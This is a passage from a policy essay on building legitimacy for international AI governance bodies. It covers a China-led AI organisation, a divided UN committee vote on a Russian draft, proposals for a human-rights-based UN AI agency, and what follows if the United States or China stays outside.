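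The organisation appeals mostly to countries that have had little part in other AI initiatives, such as the 118 that were in none of the seven the UN's advisory body examined. Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, reports that most of the 29 signatories are low- and middle-income countries and that the organisation emphasises development and technology transfer. Tanner and colleagues note that in the consultations before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments were the only group to put building countries' capacity first. Most other groups put safety first. An institution that offered poorer countries only inspections and limits would give them little reason to join.

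No older international body founded the Chinese organisation, so it cannot inherit much legitimacy that way. It could still borrow norms. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China launched in 2016, is an encouraging precedent for Beijing. The bank modelled many of its rules on those of the World Bank and similar lenders, hired people who had worked there, and financed early projects jointly with them. It opened with 57 founding members, including Britain and Germany, although the United States had urged its allies to stay away. But a bank attracts members with loans, and an AI organisation would need to offer something as valuable. The AI organisation also would not reduce catastrophic risk unless its members gave it some control over dangerous models.

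The dispute over the UN's role came to a vote in late November, when a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57. The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, reports 47 abstentions, while the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reports 42. EconoTimes also gives 47 for a trade vote the same day, so it may have repeated the number by mistake.

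The draft would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI for development, and it also covers the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Much of the opposition concerned procedure. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that the text would influence a separate UN process before the substantive talks had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Norway voted against the draft two months after its prime minister had signed the call to explore a new institution.

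The vote on the draft, 79 in favour and 57 against, does not show how many countries support international oversight of AI or a new agency, which the draft does not appear to propose. Mexico voted in favour but wanted countries to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured funding to take part in the next Dialogue.

The vote tests the idea of inheriting legitimacy through norms. According to Kommersant, the draft requires respect for human rights throughout an AI system's life cycle, and its co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea. Very similar language appears in the American-led resolution that the General Assembly adopted without a vote in March 2024. That resolution also asked countries not to use AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law, according to Global Issues' *General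 Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). Wording similar to what had unanimous support in 2024 was part of a divisive text in 2026. Adopting a norm is fairly easy, and other governments look at who is adopting it and what else comes with it.

### An agency founded on human rights

Some advocates would make human rights the foundation of a new agency. In *AI needs UN oversight*, Kirchschläger calls for an International Data-Based Systems Agency at the UN, modelled on the IAEA. It would promote safe and peaceful uses of AI, ensure that AI systems respect human rights, and help decide which products could go on the market. The Elders, a group of former leaders founded by Nelson Mandela, want countries to ask the UN General Assembly to have the International Law Commission draft a treaty for an AI safety agency. That agency would also have to ensure that countries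 use AI in line with human rights treaties.

The argument depends on existing agreement. Kirchschläger cites the 2024 resolution and one that the UN Human Rights Council adopted unanimously in 2023. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) adds UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and a report from the same year by the UN's human rights office, which recommended a ban on AI applications that cannot comply with human rights law and moratoriums on high-risk ones. Kirchschläger argues that if governments have accepted the norms, the next step is an institution to apply them.

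Governments often accept a principle because nobody can enforce it, and the unanimous resolutions are not binding, so support for them may not extend to an institution with enforcement powers. Kirchschläger also credits the IAEA with strong enforcement mechanisms, but the agency depends on the Security Council and on governments willing to act, and a human rights charter would not change that.

Too many duties could also overload the agency. An inspectorate that had to approve hiring software, protect children from chatbots and watch for loss of control would need thousands of staff, and might do its most technical work less well. Disagreements between countries about free speech could delay agreement on a test for pathogens.

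A narrower version avoids most of these problems. The agency would deal only with catastrophic risk, but its charter would protect the rights of everyone it affected. Companies could appeal against its orders, inspectors could not pass personal data to police or intelligence services, and the agency would have to refer discrimination cases to the bodies that handle them. A representative of the UN's human rights office could sit on its board. The UN's joint programme on AIDS already gives non-voting board seats to non-governmental organisations, including groups of people living with HIV.

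This would also ease some of the worry about Britain's AI Security Institute, since ministers could not drop the rights safeguards just by announcing it. And it would give the agency something to show a court if somebody in Kadi's position sued.

The careers of Robinson and Üzümcü show how the two traditions might be combined. Robinson came from the UN's human rights office, and Üzümcü ran the OPCW when it won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2013. People like them could lend a new agency some of their own credibility in its first years, before it has a record.

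### Whether refusal by the leading AI states is fatal

| Effort | Main route of inheritance | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| September call | Founding by UN member states, possibly through existing mechanisms | Neither the United States nor China signed |
| Paris Declaration | Shared members, through national institutes and authorities | Only nine states, and companies sign beside governments |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Borrowed norms, if it adopts them; no international parent | The United States is outside it, and safety is not its main purpose |
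| Russian draft at the UN | Existing UN bodies and human rights language | Many democracies object |
| Kirchschläger's agency | Founding by the UN and human rights norms | No agreement yet on powers |

The Paris route looks the most practical for the next few years, because the institutes exist and a few companies have agreed to take part. The signatories of the September call can more credibly claim to represent different regions, but they have not yet decided what they want to create. They could combine the two approaches by opening the network's evaluations to countries without an institute of their own.

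A body under the UN's Global Dialogue would have the widest membership, but it would depend on a process that may not continue. Tanner and colleagues report that the Dialogue's mandate covers only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027.

Under Buchanan and Keohane's standard, a new agency's legitimacy would suffer in different ways if the United States or China refused to join. The consent of democratic states matters, so a US refusal would weaken the agency's claim to rule, though one refusal need not defeat it. China's refusal would hardly count under the consent test because China is not a democracy. But without China, the agency could not verify much of what other countries most want to know, so it would do badly on comparative benefit.

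The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, according to the UN panel's figures, which Tanner and colleagues cite. An agency that could not inspect either country's supercomputers would have access to only about a tenth of that computing power.

The International Criminal Court is a fair example of how a new institution can get enough legitimacy from its members to exist and act, but no power over states that can ignore it. Governments agreed on its treaty at a UN conference in 1998, and more than 120 states have joined, but the United States, China and Russia have not. The court has tried and convicted people, mostly from countries with little power. Its 2023 arrest warrant for Vladimir Putin has restricted where the Russian president can travel but has not brought him closer to trial. In 2025, the United States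 imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor and several judges.

An AI agency in the same position could still set testing standards for its members to write into their own laws, collect incident reports and help countries that lack experts. But it could do very little about a model that never left an American or Chinese laboratory, unless its members found leverage beyond access to their markets.

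The signatories do have some leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, German firms make essential parts for them, and Japan supplies much of the other equipment and materials. The Netherlands and Germany signed the September call, and the Netherlands and Japan signed the Paris Declaration. Together, the three countries could in theory make supplies conditional on inspection. Neither document proposes this, and the Netherlands has so far restricted exports to China largely in line with American policy. Using the same leverage against the United States would put trade and military alliances at risk, so these governments are unlikely to try it unless there is an incident far worse than those of 2026.
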